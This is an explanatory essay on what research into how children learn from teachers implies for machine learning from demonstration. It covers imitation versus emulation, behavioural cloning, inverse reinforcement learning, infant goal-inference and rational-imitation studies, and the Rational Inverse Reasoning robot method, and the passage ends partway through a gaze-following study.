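# What research on how children learn from teachers implies for machines that learn from demonstration

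## Learning from demonstration in children and in machines

Learning from demonstration means learning a task or a goal by watching someone else act. Children learn to tie their shoelaces and brush their teeth this way. Engineers use the same phrase for machine-learning methods that train a system on examples of behaviour, usually human. A demonstration is an observed sequence of actions used for learning, whether or not anyone performed it for that purpose. The demonstrator is the person who acts, and is a teacher only if they intend the actions to inform the learner.

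Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues give an everyday example in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*. An adult making a peanut butter sandwich wipes her hands on a paper towel before opening the jar. A child who has never watched anyone make a sandwich could draw at least four conclusions. Wiping might be part of how the jar opens. It might be hygiene, something people do before touching any food. It might be this household's custom when making sandwiches. Or it might be incidental, because the adult had something on her fingers.

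These conclusions lead to different behaviour later. A child who thinks that wiping opens jars will wipe before opening a jar of nails. A child who took it for hygiene will ignore the towel when fetching nails but use it before peeling an orange. A child who took it for a custom should wipe even with clean hands, at least in this house, and one who thought it incidental has no reason to copy it. The child has seen the same thing in all four cases, and because the same actions can serve many goals, a learner cannot tell from the demonstration alone what to take from it.

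Repeated demonstrations can help a child work out why an adult performs each action, but only if the adult's behaviour varies. As Buchsbaum and colleagues point out, a child who watches several sandwiches being made may notice that the adult always turns the lid counter-clockwise but only sometimes wipes her hands, and may infer that the jar opens without the wiping. If she wipes her hands every time, the child can't tell from repetition alone whether wiping helps open the jar, keeps things clean or is just a custom.

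A calculation in the same paper shows that demonstrations can leave several possible causes open, and that the learner's assumptions about toys and adults affect which actions it tries. In the example, a toy plays music after someone knocks on it, rolls it and squishes it, and plays again after a different first action followed by the same roll and squish. The cause could be either full sequence, the roll and squish together, or the squish alone. For a learner with no prior preference among these hypotheses, the model gives a probability of 0.28 to trying roll-and-squish, 0.28 to trying the squish alone, and 0.21 to trying each full sequence. If the learner instead expects an effect to have few causes and adults not to perform pointless actions, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.34 to trying roll-and-squish and 0.09 to trying the squish alone.

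### Copying actions and copying results

Psychologists distinguish imitation from emulation. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* (Gärdenfors, 2017) defines imitation as observing a sequence of actions and trying to perform the same actions, and emulation as observing the outcome and trying to reach it by any means. After watching someone spread peanut butter on bread, a child who imitates copies the wiping, twisting and spreading, while a child who emulates gets peanut butter onto bread in any way that works, perhaps from a jar that is already open.

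A child using either strategy doesn't learn what the wiping was for. The emulator leaves out a step that mattered if the point was hygiene, and the imitator keeps a useless step if the adult only had sticky fingers.

Emulation is also easy to confuse with understanding a goal. Researchers at first proposed that emulation involves no such understanding, since a learner can work from the visible result alone. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites evidence against that as a general account, because toddlers complete actions that an adult has tried and failed to finish, where there is no result to copy. So a learner may copy the actions, reproduce the result or infer what the demonstrator intended, and can do one without the others. These distinctions do not sort learners neatly into types. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten,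 McGuigan and colleagues draw on experiments with both species to question the late twentieth-century view of children as imitators and chimpanzees as emulators.

### Behavioural cloning

Machine methods divide in a roughly similar way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes two main strategies. A machine can learn the demonstrator's actions directly, or it can learn a reward function that would explain them.

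Behavioural cloning is the direct way to learn from demonstration. It uses a set of demonstrated state-action pairs to train a policy, a function that takes any state and returns an action. Each pair records a situation, called the state, and the action the demonstrator took in it. For a robot that makes sandwiches, the state might be a camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and the action might be the motor command that a human operator gave at that instant. Engineers choose a model with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and a loss that measures how far its predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones, such as the mean squared difference. They then adjust the parameters to make the loss over the whole set as small as they can.

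This procedure takes no account of an action's purpose. If the operator always wiped the gripper before reaching for the jar, then wiping is the correct output at that point, just as twisting is the correct output once the gripper holds the lid. Gammelli and colleagues list "What should we learn to imitate?" among the questions a designer must answer, because demonstrations contain much information irrelevant to the task. Plain cloning leaves that question to whoever selects the data. It also allows a policy to tie an action to a feature of the scene that merely accompanied it.

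When a cloned policy runs, its small errors can also carry the robot into states that the demonstrator never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes larger errors, which carry it further off. Engineers call this covariate shift. In one remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the robot acts, the expert says what he or she would have done in each state it reached, and the robot trains again with those answers added to the data.

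Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) compare behavioural cloning with human imitation in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*. The comparison is fair for the output, since both reproduce actions, but weaker for the learner. A child who copies an adult's hand-wiping may have an idea of why the adult did it, and may skip the step when that reason no longer applies. The loss used in behavioural cloning measures only how closely the learner's actions match the demonstrator's.

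### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores states or actions, and the system searches for behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would make it sensible. Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has only an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at a junction the expert never passed. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the expert's routes.

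To make the inference, a learner needs an assumption about how a demonstrator with a given reward function would act. A common one is that the demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes slips, and slips less often when the mistake would be costly. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, write it as

P(action | state, R) ∝ exp(Q*(state, action) / λ)

The left side is the probability that a demonstrator with reward function R takes this action in this state. Q*(state, action) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The exponential function, exp, makes these values positive, and the sign ∝ means that each result is divided by their sum over all available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is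 close to zero, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the choice is nearly random.

The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. Bayes' rule then turns the question round:

P(R | demonstration) = P(demonstration | R) × P(R) / Σ P(demonstration | R′) × P(R′)

Here P(R) is how plausible the learner found the reward function R before the demonstration, and P(R | demonstration) is how plausible the learner finds it afterward. The sum Σ runs over every candidate reward function R′ so that the probabilities add up to one.

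The sandwich example can be worked through with invented numbers. The jar is closed, and the adult can either wipe her hands or go straight to the lid. Suppose that wiping is worth 2 points more than going straight to the lid if she cares about clean food, and 1 point less if she cares only about eating soon. With λ at 1, she would wipe with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. A learner who thought the two cases equally likely and saw her wipe should put the probability that she cares about clean food at about 0.77. If the adult were much noisier, with λ at 5, that probability would rise only to 0.57.

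A third candidate is an adult who wipes because that is the custom. If custom also makes wiping worth 2 points more, hygiene and custom predict the wiping equally well, so the odds between them do not change however many such sandwiches the learner watches the adult make.

Inverse reinforcement learning therefore makes the ambiguity of demonstrations precise but does not remove it. If the expert is assumed to act optimally, even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Researchers add criteria for choosing among reward functions. Maximum-margin methods look for one under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by a clear margin, and maximum-entropy methods assume as little as possible beyond matching the expert's behaviour. For some purposes, the learner does not need the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent on fast roads, a policy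 that matches the expert's feature totals will score about as well as the expert, even if the learner has the weights wrong.

The true reward matters when conditions change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, in theory, demonstrations from a single environment leave the reward partly undetermined, but demonstrations from as few as two environments can resolve it if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Similarly, a child can watch an adult make a sandwich straight after washing up. Wiping cannot make clean hands cleaner, so an adult who still wipes their hands is probably following a custom. Repeated demonstrations with dirty hands could not show whether the wiping was for cleanliness or custom.

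Inferring a reward is also different from emulation. A reward function can score the process as well as the result, so a robot that had inferred that the adult cared about hygiene would keep its gripper clean, while an emulator would not. The robot might also use a different method from the adult's, which is useful for a machine with a different body.

Inverse reinforcement learning has been connected with psychology from the start. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, one of their two motives was the use of reinforcement learning as a model of how humans and animals learn, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The same work cautions that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features an engineer writes down inevitably omit things the expert cared about.

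### Human examples in current systems

In 2026 most large systems that learn from human examples use something close to cloning. In robotics the leading type is the vision-language-action model, which starts from a network trained on web images and text and learns to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that these models usually take camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's body, and output a short sequence of future actions. Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the commands. One model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperation. Some developers now add reinforcement learning after training on demonstrations.

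Developers also use video of people at work, including 20,000 hours of first-person video for the model GR00T N1.7. Such video contains no robot commands, so some systems learn a compressed code for the actions in it, and a small decoder translates the code into robot movements.

The people in this footage have very different relations to the learner. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film physical tasks from their own point of view and whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, India, where Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons while a camera she wears records her hands. It was the third time she had worn one, but she learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots, so she was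 a demonstrator but in no sense a teacher.

Language models learn from examples during supervised fine-tuning, which trains them on prompts paired with good responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective as making each token (a word or piece of a word) of the example response as probable as possible, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning in which the states are text and the actions are tokens. Unlike Kirubakaran, someone who writes an example response intends it as an example, but the objective treats it the same as text that nobody wrote to teach anything.

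The demonstrations that language models learn from now often come from other machines, though people wrote much of the early material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Natural Instructions, a 2022 collection of 61 tasks with human-written instructions and 193,000 worked examples, and traces a move since then towards machine-generated data. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, notes that collecting expert examples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often use a strong model's successful solutions to train a weaker one. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers drew mainly on existing datasets and added collected and synthetic examples.

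### What could carry over from research on children

Research on children could inform machine learning in three ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Research on how children learn from teachers could describe the learning problem by specifying what a learner has to work out and which observations would settle it. The sandwich example does this. Such a description applies to any learner that faces the same ambiguity, even if children turn out to handle it badly.

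Research on how children learn from teachers could supply a learning mechanism, a procedure that children use and that engineers could build. This would require evidence of how children reach their conclusions, as well as which conclusions they reach. Buchsbaum and colleagues call their model an ideal observer model, meaning that it calculates which conclusions the evidence supports. Children may reach those conclusions without performing anything like that calculation. Even a mechanism that children use may depend on knowledge that a machine lacks, such as what hands and towels are for.

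Finally, this research could supply facts about how human teachers behave. According to Gärdenfors, adults who demonstrate something to a child exaggerate their movements, stress where each one begins and ends, and pause before and after the task. A machine that learns from people could exploit these regularities without resembling a child. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) draw a related distinction for engineers between models of how people make decisions, which describe demonstrators, and models of how people interpret others' decisions, which describe learners.

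Findings about teachers apply to machine learning only if the people in the training data behave like the people in the studies. An operator who guides a robot through a task to teach it might well slow down at the difficult part. Nobody had told Kirubakaran that anything would learn from her recording, so research on how adults demonstrate tasks to children gives little reason to expect that she slowed down in the same way.

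## Working out the goal behind an action

Anyone who watched Kirubakaran's recording could tell she was trying to pack aprons, although she was not trying to teach. Infants seem to work out such goals before they can talk. The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants do this by assuming that people reach their goals by the most efficient means the situation allows. They call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance, after the Greek word for purpose.

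### Efficiency as a clue to the goal

The stance links a goal, an action and the constraints on the person acting, such as a wall in the way. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely explain that an observer who knows any two of these can infer the third. If a woman walks round a wall and stops at a toy, the observer can infer that she wanted the toy. If the observer knows she wants the toy and sees nothing in her way, the observer can predict that she will walk straight to it. If she wants the toy but walks towards it in a curve, there is probably an obstacle on the floor that the observer can't see.

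Allen Newell introduced a similar assumption in computing in 1982. Under his principle of rationality for knowledge-based systems, an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals will select that action. Gergely and Csibra's version adds that the action should be the most efficient one available.

An infant could reason this way without attributing beliefs or desires to the actor. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) suggests that infants at first consider only the world as they themselves see it, including whether an obstacle is there and what the end state is. An infant who reasoned like this would be puzzled by an actor who took a detour because she wrongly believed a wall was in the way.

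Researchers infer what a 12-month-old expects from how long she looks at an event. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes the usual method. Infants watch one event repeatedly until they reach a set criterion, a process called habituation, and then see two variations of it. If they look longer at one variation, they can tell the two apart, and researchers usually take this as a sign that the variation violated an expectation.

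In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) used this method to test whether infants expect efficient action. They argued that a convincing test must put the agent in a new situation, where the rational action differs from the old movement. Suppose an agent has gone round a wall several times to reach an object, and then the wall disappears. An infant who has learned only the movement should find the detour familiar, while one who expects efficiency should find it odd and be unsurprised by the straight path, even though that path is new. The researchers concluded from their results that 12-month-olds could identify the agent's goal and judge whether its actions were a rational way to reach it.

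Later work supports the idea that infants expect others to act efficiently. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* describes an experiment in which a helper removed an obstacle from a character's path, and the character then either went straight to its object or took a needless detour. The 24 infants, all 12 months old, looked longer at the detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at the inefficient action than if they don't. A related experiment in the same work found no support for the more demanding idea that infants this age understand helping as making another's task easier.

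Other researchers have looked for the expectation in younger infants. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate showed infants an agent that repeatedly took the same roundabout path to an object. One group saw a wall that made the path necessary, and the other saw no wall. Hernik and Southgate predicted that only the first group would treat the object as the agent's goal. Király and colleagues cite the study as evidence for teleological reasoning. In *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, Gredebäck and Melinder (2011) report that four-month-olds are sensitive to irrational actions when a barrier is present, while six-month-olds react even without one. Gredebäck and Melinder leave open whether this sensitivity is innate or comes from watching many people act efficiently.

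### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In these experiments the agent usually reaches its goal. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, asked whether children could work out a goal that an adult never reached. He tested 40 children aged 18 months, in four groups of ten, using five objects his laboratory had built so that no child could have seen them before.

One object was a dumbbell made of two halves that fitted tightly together. The first group of children saw an adult pull it apart. The second group saw the adult grip the ends and pull, but one hand slipped off, first on one side, then on the other. The adult also tried to press a button with a stick but missed to the left, to the right and above it, and tried to hang a loop on a prong but dropped it each time. Children saw three failures with each object and then had 20 seconds to play with it. The adult did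 not use words or facial expressions to convey failure.

The other two groups were controls, which showed how often children would perform the same acts without seeing an adult complete or attempt them. They were needed because a child might pull at a dumbbell just because it looks as if it should come apart. Children who saw only failed attempts tended to perform the intended act, so Meltzoff concluded that they could infer what the adult meant to do.

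This is hard to explain as copying either actions or results. The child had seen the hand slip but did not reproduce the slip, and had never seen the dumbbell in two halves. The teleological stance can explain it if the child infers the missing goal from the action and the constraints. Gripping both ends and pulling hard is an efficient way to separate two halves that stick together, but achieves almost no other goal efficiently.

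In a second experiment, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a mechanical device that traced the same movements. Children who watched it did not produce the intended acts, so the movements alone were not enough to suggest the goal. Meltzoff took this as evidence that toddlers understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals and intentions. He was more cautious about whether 18-month-olds think of intentions as mental states that cause behaviour, and thought they might still be developing that understanding.

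### The head-touch study

If infants know which actions are efficient, they might also use this knowledge to decide what to copy. A 1988 experiment by Meltzoff seemed to show that they do not. An adult leaned forward and switched on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the 14-month-olds who had watched her did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. No infant in the control group used their head.

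Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suggested that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free but she hadn't used them, so they inferred that using the head might have some advantage. To test this, the researchers had the adult pretend to be cold and wrap herself in a blanket. For 14 infants, she held the blanket closed with both hands, which gave her a reason to touch the lamp with her head. For 13 infants, her hands were visibly free when she touched it with her head.

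A week later, nine of the 13 infants (69%) who had seen the demonstrator's hands free touched the lamp with their heads, compared with three of the 14 (21%) who had seen the hands occupied. Every infant also pressed the lamp by hand, so even those who copied the head touch knew the easier way.

The researchers called this rational imitation. When the adult's hands were occupied, the blanket explained why she used her head, so infants, whose own hands were free, had no reason to copy her. When her hands were free, nothing visible explained the head touch, so infants tried it too. Király and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the original study or the theory behind it, later criticised this explanation as unfalsifiable, because infants counted as following the principle of rationality whether they copied the head touch or ignored it.

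*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) found the same pattern with a different task. An adult moved a toy animal to an endpoint in a particular way, either with a barrier that left no alternative or with no barrier. Király and colleagues list this among four studies that reproduced selective copying in infants of 12 or 14 months, across several tasks.

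### What happens when nobody addresses the infant

In the original study, the adult had also looked at the infants and spoken to them. Such signals, called ostensive cues, show someone that they are being addressed. *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)* (Jacob, 2009) describes a follow-up that Gergely and Csibra reported in 2005, in which the difference between the free-hands and occupied-hands conditions disappeared when the adult gave neither cue.

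Király and colleagues made such a comparison with 69 infants aged 14 months. In the communicative version, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact between head touches. In the other version, she came in while the infant was playing about two metres away, rang a buzzer to attract attention, touched the lamp with her head and left without looking at the infant. The researchers tested the infants ten minutes later.

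| What the infants saw | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 used their heads | 4 of 17 |
| Adult ignored the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

The first row reproduces the original finding. The difference in the second row runs the other way and could easily be due to chance. Király and colleagues conclude that infants reproduced arbitrary actions only after a communicative demonstration. Adding across the rows, however, 15 of 34 infants used their heads when the adult had addressed them, and 13 of 35 did so when she had not. In Meltzoff's experiment, no infant did so without a demonstration. The cues seem to have affected the conditions under which infants copied the head touch much more than how many copied it.

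The two versions also differed in whether the adult who had touched the lamp was in the room during the test. She was present in the communicative version but not in the other. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which she addressed every infant and the test took place a week later. Nine of 13 infants used their heads when she was present, and nine of 18 did when she was absent. That difference was not statistically significant, although an experiment with groups this small could easily have missed a moderate effect of her presence. In a further condition she stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, so that it never lit up, and only one infant of 14 copied her. Being addressed was therefore not enough to make most infants copy an odd movement, and a visible result seems to have mattered too.

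### Two rival explanations

In 2011 Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Harold Bekkering, a co-author of the head-touch study, proposed an explanation that does not require infants to judge efficiency. On their account, seeing an action activates the infant's own programme for making that movement, which they call motor resonance. A striking effect, such as a light coming on, then links the programme to the object. Infants copy what they can match to movements they are able to make. This could explain the effect of the blanket if leaning forward with both arms wrapped up is harder for an infant to match than leaning forward with hands on the table.

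Király and colleagues raise two objections to the motor resonance explanation. First, motor resonance should work whether or not the adult addresses the infant, so it does not predict the difference between the rows of the table. Second, infants copied the movement loosely. Of the 28 infants who used their heads, only three first touched the lamp with their foreheads. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, and eight brought their heads within ten centimetres without touching it. The researchers infer that infants had learned the goal "touch the lamp with the head" and reached it in their own ways. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because a 14-month-old trying to copy the exact movement might also miss with the forehead and land on the mouth.

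Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) offered the other rival explanation in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They suspected that an adult wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. When they changed how much the surroundings stood out, they got the opposite of what rational imitation predicts. According to a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, copying in the occupied-hands condition rose to around 70% when infants had five minutes to get used to the blanket before the demonstration. If infants had been reasoning about the adult's hands, extra time to see that her hands were occupied should not have made them copy more.

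Király and colleagues reply that the blanket looked the same whether or not the adult addressed the infant, yet only the infants she addressed copied selectively. Distraction is therefore unlikely to be the complete explanation. However, they did not repeat the five-minute warm-up, so their experiment doesn't explain the main result of Beisert and colleagues. The head-touch pattern has appeared in several studies, but it is still uncertain whether infants produced it by judging efficiency. The looking-time studies are better evidence that infants expect efficient action, because they don't depend on what infants choose to copy.

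### Inverse planning

Planning means finding actions that would achieve a given goal. Inverse planning reverses this by inferring from the actions which goal would have led a sensible planner to choose them. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes the demonstrator is approximately rational and uses Bayes' rule to compare explanations. It is a formal version of the teleological stance in which the planner's model of the situation includes the constraints.

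Suppose a learner in the head-touch study considers two possible goals: to light the lamp by any contact, or to light it with the head. Suppose also that an adult who cares only about the light values using a hand 2 points more than using her head. With the noise setting λ at 1 in the rule for noisy choice, that adult would use her head with probability 0.12 if her hands were free. An adult who wants to light the lamp with her head would do so with probability 1. A learner who began by thinking the two goals equally likely should give the second a probability of 0.89 after seeing an adult with free hands use her head.

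If the adult's hands are occupied, she can only use her head, so she would do so with probability 1 under either goal. The learner's probability for each goal should therefore stay at 0.5. The head touch is strong evidence about her goal only when her hands are free.

The answer also depends on the learner's prior beliefs. If the learner initially gave the head rule a probability of only 0.1, free hands would raise it to 0.48. A cue that made infants expect to learn something new could work by raising that initial probability. This would fit the communicative results of Király and colleagues, although their experiment did not test this calculation.

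### How Rational Inverse Reasoning works

Earlier inverse-planning systems usually chose among a short list of goals. A household robot can't have such a list, because the demonstrator might want the utensils in a pot, upright, in order of size, or arranged in a way nobody anticipated. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) instead have a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, write the candidate goals as short computer programs. Their method uses one to three demonstrations per task. They note that behavioural cloning typically needs hundreds or thousands.

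A person first steers a robot arm through a task using a virtual-reality headset. Software then reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and records which relations hold at each moment, such as "the mug is on the coaster" or "the gripper is holding the spoon".

The vision-language model then proposes several explanations of what the demonstrator was trying to do. Each is a Python function that takes a list of the objects in a scene and returns goals, the order to achieve them in, and any constraints. A program for tidying up might find every piece of fruit and require it to be in the bowl, then find every utensil and require it to be upright in the cup. The program can apply to a different kitchen because it refers to kinds of object, not to positions on one table.

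Next, the system uses Bayes' rule to score each program by how plausible it was before the demonstrations and how probable it makes them. In practice, the prior plausibility comes mostly from which programs the vision-language model proposes. The probability of each demonstration comes from a task-and-motion planner, which chooses a sequence of operations, such as picking up and placing, and then looks for grasps and movements that can carry them out.

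The planner first checks whether the demonstration achieved what the program requires. If it did, the planner generates other strategies that would also have satisfied the program and compares them with the demonstrator's. For a program that requires a mug on a coaster, one alternative is to pull the coaster closer before putting the mug down. Zandonati and colleagues point out that a detour suggests an intended intermediate goal only when a more direct plan was available. The head-touch study is based on the same reasoning.

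To compare strategies, the system samples many ways of executing each one and computes what the researchers call its free energy:

F = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × cost))

The cost might be the length of the movement. Impossible executions contribute zero to the average, and β sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers lower-cost options. When β is 1, a strategy whose ten sampled executions all cost 2 has a free energy of 2, while a strategy with one execution that costs 1 and nine impossible ones has a free energy of 3.3. The model predicts that the demonstrator will prefer the first strategy, because people tend to choose plans that work reliably over plans that need a lucky grasp.

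A further adjustment rewards programs that explain details of the demonstration. A demonstrator who keeps a mug upright satisfies both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster upright". If only one in 50 of the low-effort ways to do the first also kept the mug upright, the demonstration would favour the second program by a factor of about 50. Without this adjustment, the system could miss constraints that take the demonstrator almost no extra effort to respect.

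Finally, the scores go back to the vision-language model with notes on what failed, and it writes improved programs. One candidate put the utensils in the cup before the other items went into the bowl, and the planner's output showed that this order was wrong. Another candidate had the order right, and the model refined it by requiring the utensils to be upright. The researchers used three rounds in their two-dimensional tests. The robot then runs the best program in a new scene, where the planner computes new movements.

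### How well it works

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 simulated tasks in which someone moves coloured shapes around a table seen from above. Twenty-five were mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to the bottom-left corner. The other ten added conditions, counting or more complicated sorting. The baseline used the same vision-language model, which was given the reconstructed scene and could revise its own answers, but the planner did not score them. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the learned program produced the right behaviour in a new scene.

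| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scoring | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| More complicated, three demonstrations | 24.0% | 14.5% |

On the spatial tasks, extra demonstrations helped the full method far more than they helped the baseline. A vision-language model can suggest plausible goals after one video, but it seems to need the planner to make good use of two more videos.

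The researchers also asked 24 people to watch the same videos and describe the tasks, and kept the answers of 23. Their descriptions were often wrong. With three demonstrations, the method's best guess was correct more often than the descriptions people gave after one demonstration, but less often than those they gave after three. The correct program was among the method's top five guesses about as often as people gave the correct description.

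On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, such as sorting blocks into matching bowls, the method succeeded in new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Zandonati and colleagues report that these rates are 34 and 28 percentage points higher than those from planning with a vision-language model alone. When they removed only the planner's scoring, success after three demonstrations fell by 47 points to 10%, so the 28-point gain was probably measured against a stronger variant of the baseline.

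These rates measure whether the planned behaviour was correct in reconstructions of real scenes. The physical arm also missed or dropped objects when it carried out the plans. The method recovered the intended program for three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three, and no baseline recovered any. Four tasks are too few to show how often the method would succeed across a household, and the researchers did not compare it with a cloned policy on the same tasks.

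The system also starts with much that it does not learn from the few demonstrations. Engineers supply the planner, its picking, moving and placing operations, and the list of relations it can check, and they define how efficiency is measured. The vision-language model already has knowledge of fruit, cups and ordinary household aims from its training, and its instructions include worked examples of programs. The system does not learn new movements, so it could not learn from a demonstration of pouring unless someone added pouring to the planner.

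### What carries over, and the cost of assuming efficiency

A learner can infer a goal from an action only by comparing it with what the demonstrator could have done instead, whichever explanation of the head-touch results is right. Developers therefore need data that show the demonstrator's constraints. A video showing only the lamp and the adult's face would leave out the blanket, so no learner could tell whether she had chosen to use her head.

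A learner must also distinguish the demonstrator's constraints from its own. If infants reason as Gergely and Csibra propose, those who saw the blanket understood that the adult couldn't use her hands but that they could use their own. Rational Inverse Reasoning avoids this difficulty because its demonstrators use the same kind of robot arm that will later do the task. A machine that learns from Kirubakaran's recording would need a model of what a person with two hands, a table and a stack of aprons can easily do.

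The infant findings give less guidance on how to design the learning mechanism. The looking-time studies show that infants distinguish efficient from inefficient actions, but not that they do so by generating alternative plans and comparing the effort each requires. If infants learn from experience to expect efficiency, a machine might do the same given enough data, whereas Rational Inverse Reasoning has the expectation built in.

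Rational Inverse Reasoning can't infer a goal that the demonstrator never reached, because it first checks whether the demonstration achieved the proposed goal and assigns that goal a probability of zero if it didn't. Zandonati and colleagues give the example of someone who holds a mug over a coaster and then moves it elsewhere. The system can't infer that the person meant to put the mug on the coaster. In Meltzoff's failed-attempt study, the adult's hand slipped off the dumbbell every time, so a system shown only those attempts would rule out the correct goal. The system can handle someone who puts the mug in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake, because that person eventually reaches the goal.

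This limitation is specific to the shortcut. An inverse planner could instead score each movement by how much it advanced a possible goal, so gripping and pulling would count as evidence even if the dumbbell stayed in one piece. The researchers rejected this for their robot because it would require solving a planning problem at many points in every demonstration, for every candidate program.

People also complete tasks inefficiently, and a learner that expects efficiency will look for a purpose in their mistakes. If an operator swings the arm wide because the headset lags, the learner may infer that the arm should avoid the empty space it went around. Engineers can reduce this risk by assuming a noisier demonstrator, but the learner then learns less from each deliberate choice. In the lamp example, suppose the learner gives the head rule a starting probability of 0.1. After one head touch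 with free hands, that probability would rise to 0.48 if λ is 1, but only to 0.22 if λ is 5. With λ at 5, the learner would need three such demonstrations to reach 0.63.

Even that calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent. An operator whose headset always lags will make the same wide swing every time, and each repetition will make the learner more confident in a goal the operator never had.

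## Signals that a demonstration is meant as teaching

A learner that expects efficiency also struggles when people act for good but invisible reasons. If the adult making a sandwich wipes her hands to keep germs off the bread, the bread looks the same either way, so a child who judges by visible results cannot tell the wiping from wasted effort.

Csibra and Gergely, in *Natural pedagogy* (2009), call such knowledge cognitively opaque and argue that it is hard to acquire just by watching, and that human communication is specifically adapted to pass it on. An adult who wants a child to learn about the towel can draw attention to it, so the child doesn't have to work out which of a dozen movements matter. If the child also assumes that adults teach things that hold generally, one demonstration is enough; otherwise the child would have to watch many people make sandwiches.

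The theory makes three claims about infants. They notice signals that someone is addressing them. They then expect that person to show them something, so they look where the person looks or points. Finally, they take what they see as general knowledge about a kind of thing rather than a fact about one object at one moment. In the sandwich example, an adult catches the child's eye, says her name and looks at the towel. The child looks at the towel too, and learns that people wipe their hands before handling food. An infant could notice the signals without doing the other two things, so each claim needs its own evidence.

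### Noticing the signals

Adults look infants in the eye, say their names, respond when they move or babble, and speak to them in a higher and more varied pitch than with other adults. There is good evidence that infants are drawn to these ostensive cues. Silverstein (2020), in *Evaluating the replicability and specificity of evidence for natural pedagogy theory*, reviews studies in which newborns preferred faces with a direct gaze, though not when the faces were upside down. A study across many laboratories found that infants aged 3 to 15 months prefer infant-directed speech. The preference was strongest in older infants and in North American infants, who were used to the kind of English in the recordings. Experience therefore probably strengthens the preference.

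Infants can be drawn to a signal without knowing what it is for. Csibra, in *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, argues that infants can tell that someone means to communicate with them before they know what the message is, because they can decode the signals separately from the message. In *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2016) offers simpler explanations for the same preferences. She points out that the photographs with a direct gaze showed more of the dark iris, which made them more face-like, and newborns may prefer faces. Hearing also matures first for high frequencies, so infants may like infant-directed speech because they can hear it better.

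Other animals have similar preferences. Heyes cites studies in which gibbons a few weeks old and rhesus monkeys one week old preferred eye contact, and in which newly hatched quail were more likely to approach a call if it had earlier answered their own. So it is well established that ostensive cues attract infants, but much less certain that this attraction evolved to help them learn from teachers.

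### Looking where an adult looks

If infants expect an adult who addresses them to show them something, they should be more likely to follow that adult's gaze. *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008) tested this with infants about six and a half months old. The infants watched videos of a woman sitting behind a table with a toy on either side of her. She first looked down for two seconds. In one version she then looked into the camera and raised her eyebrows. In the other she kept looking down while a moving cartoon covered her head for the same length of time. In both versions she then turned to look at one of the toys.

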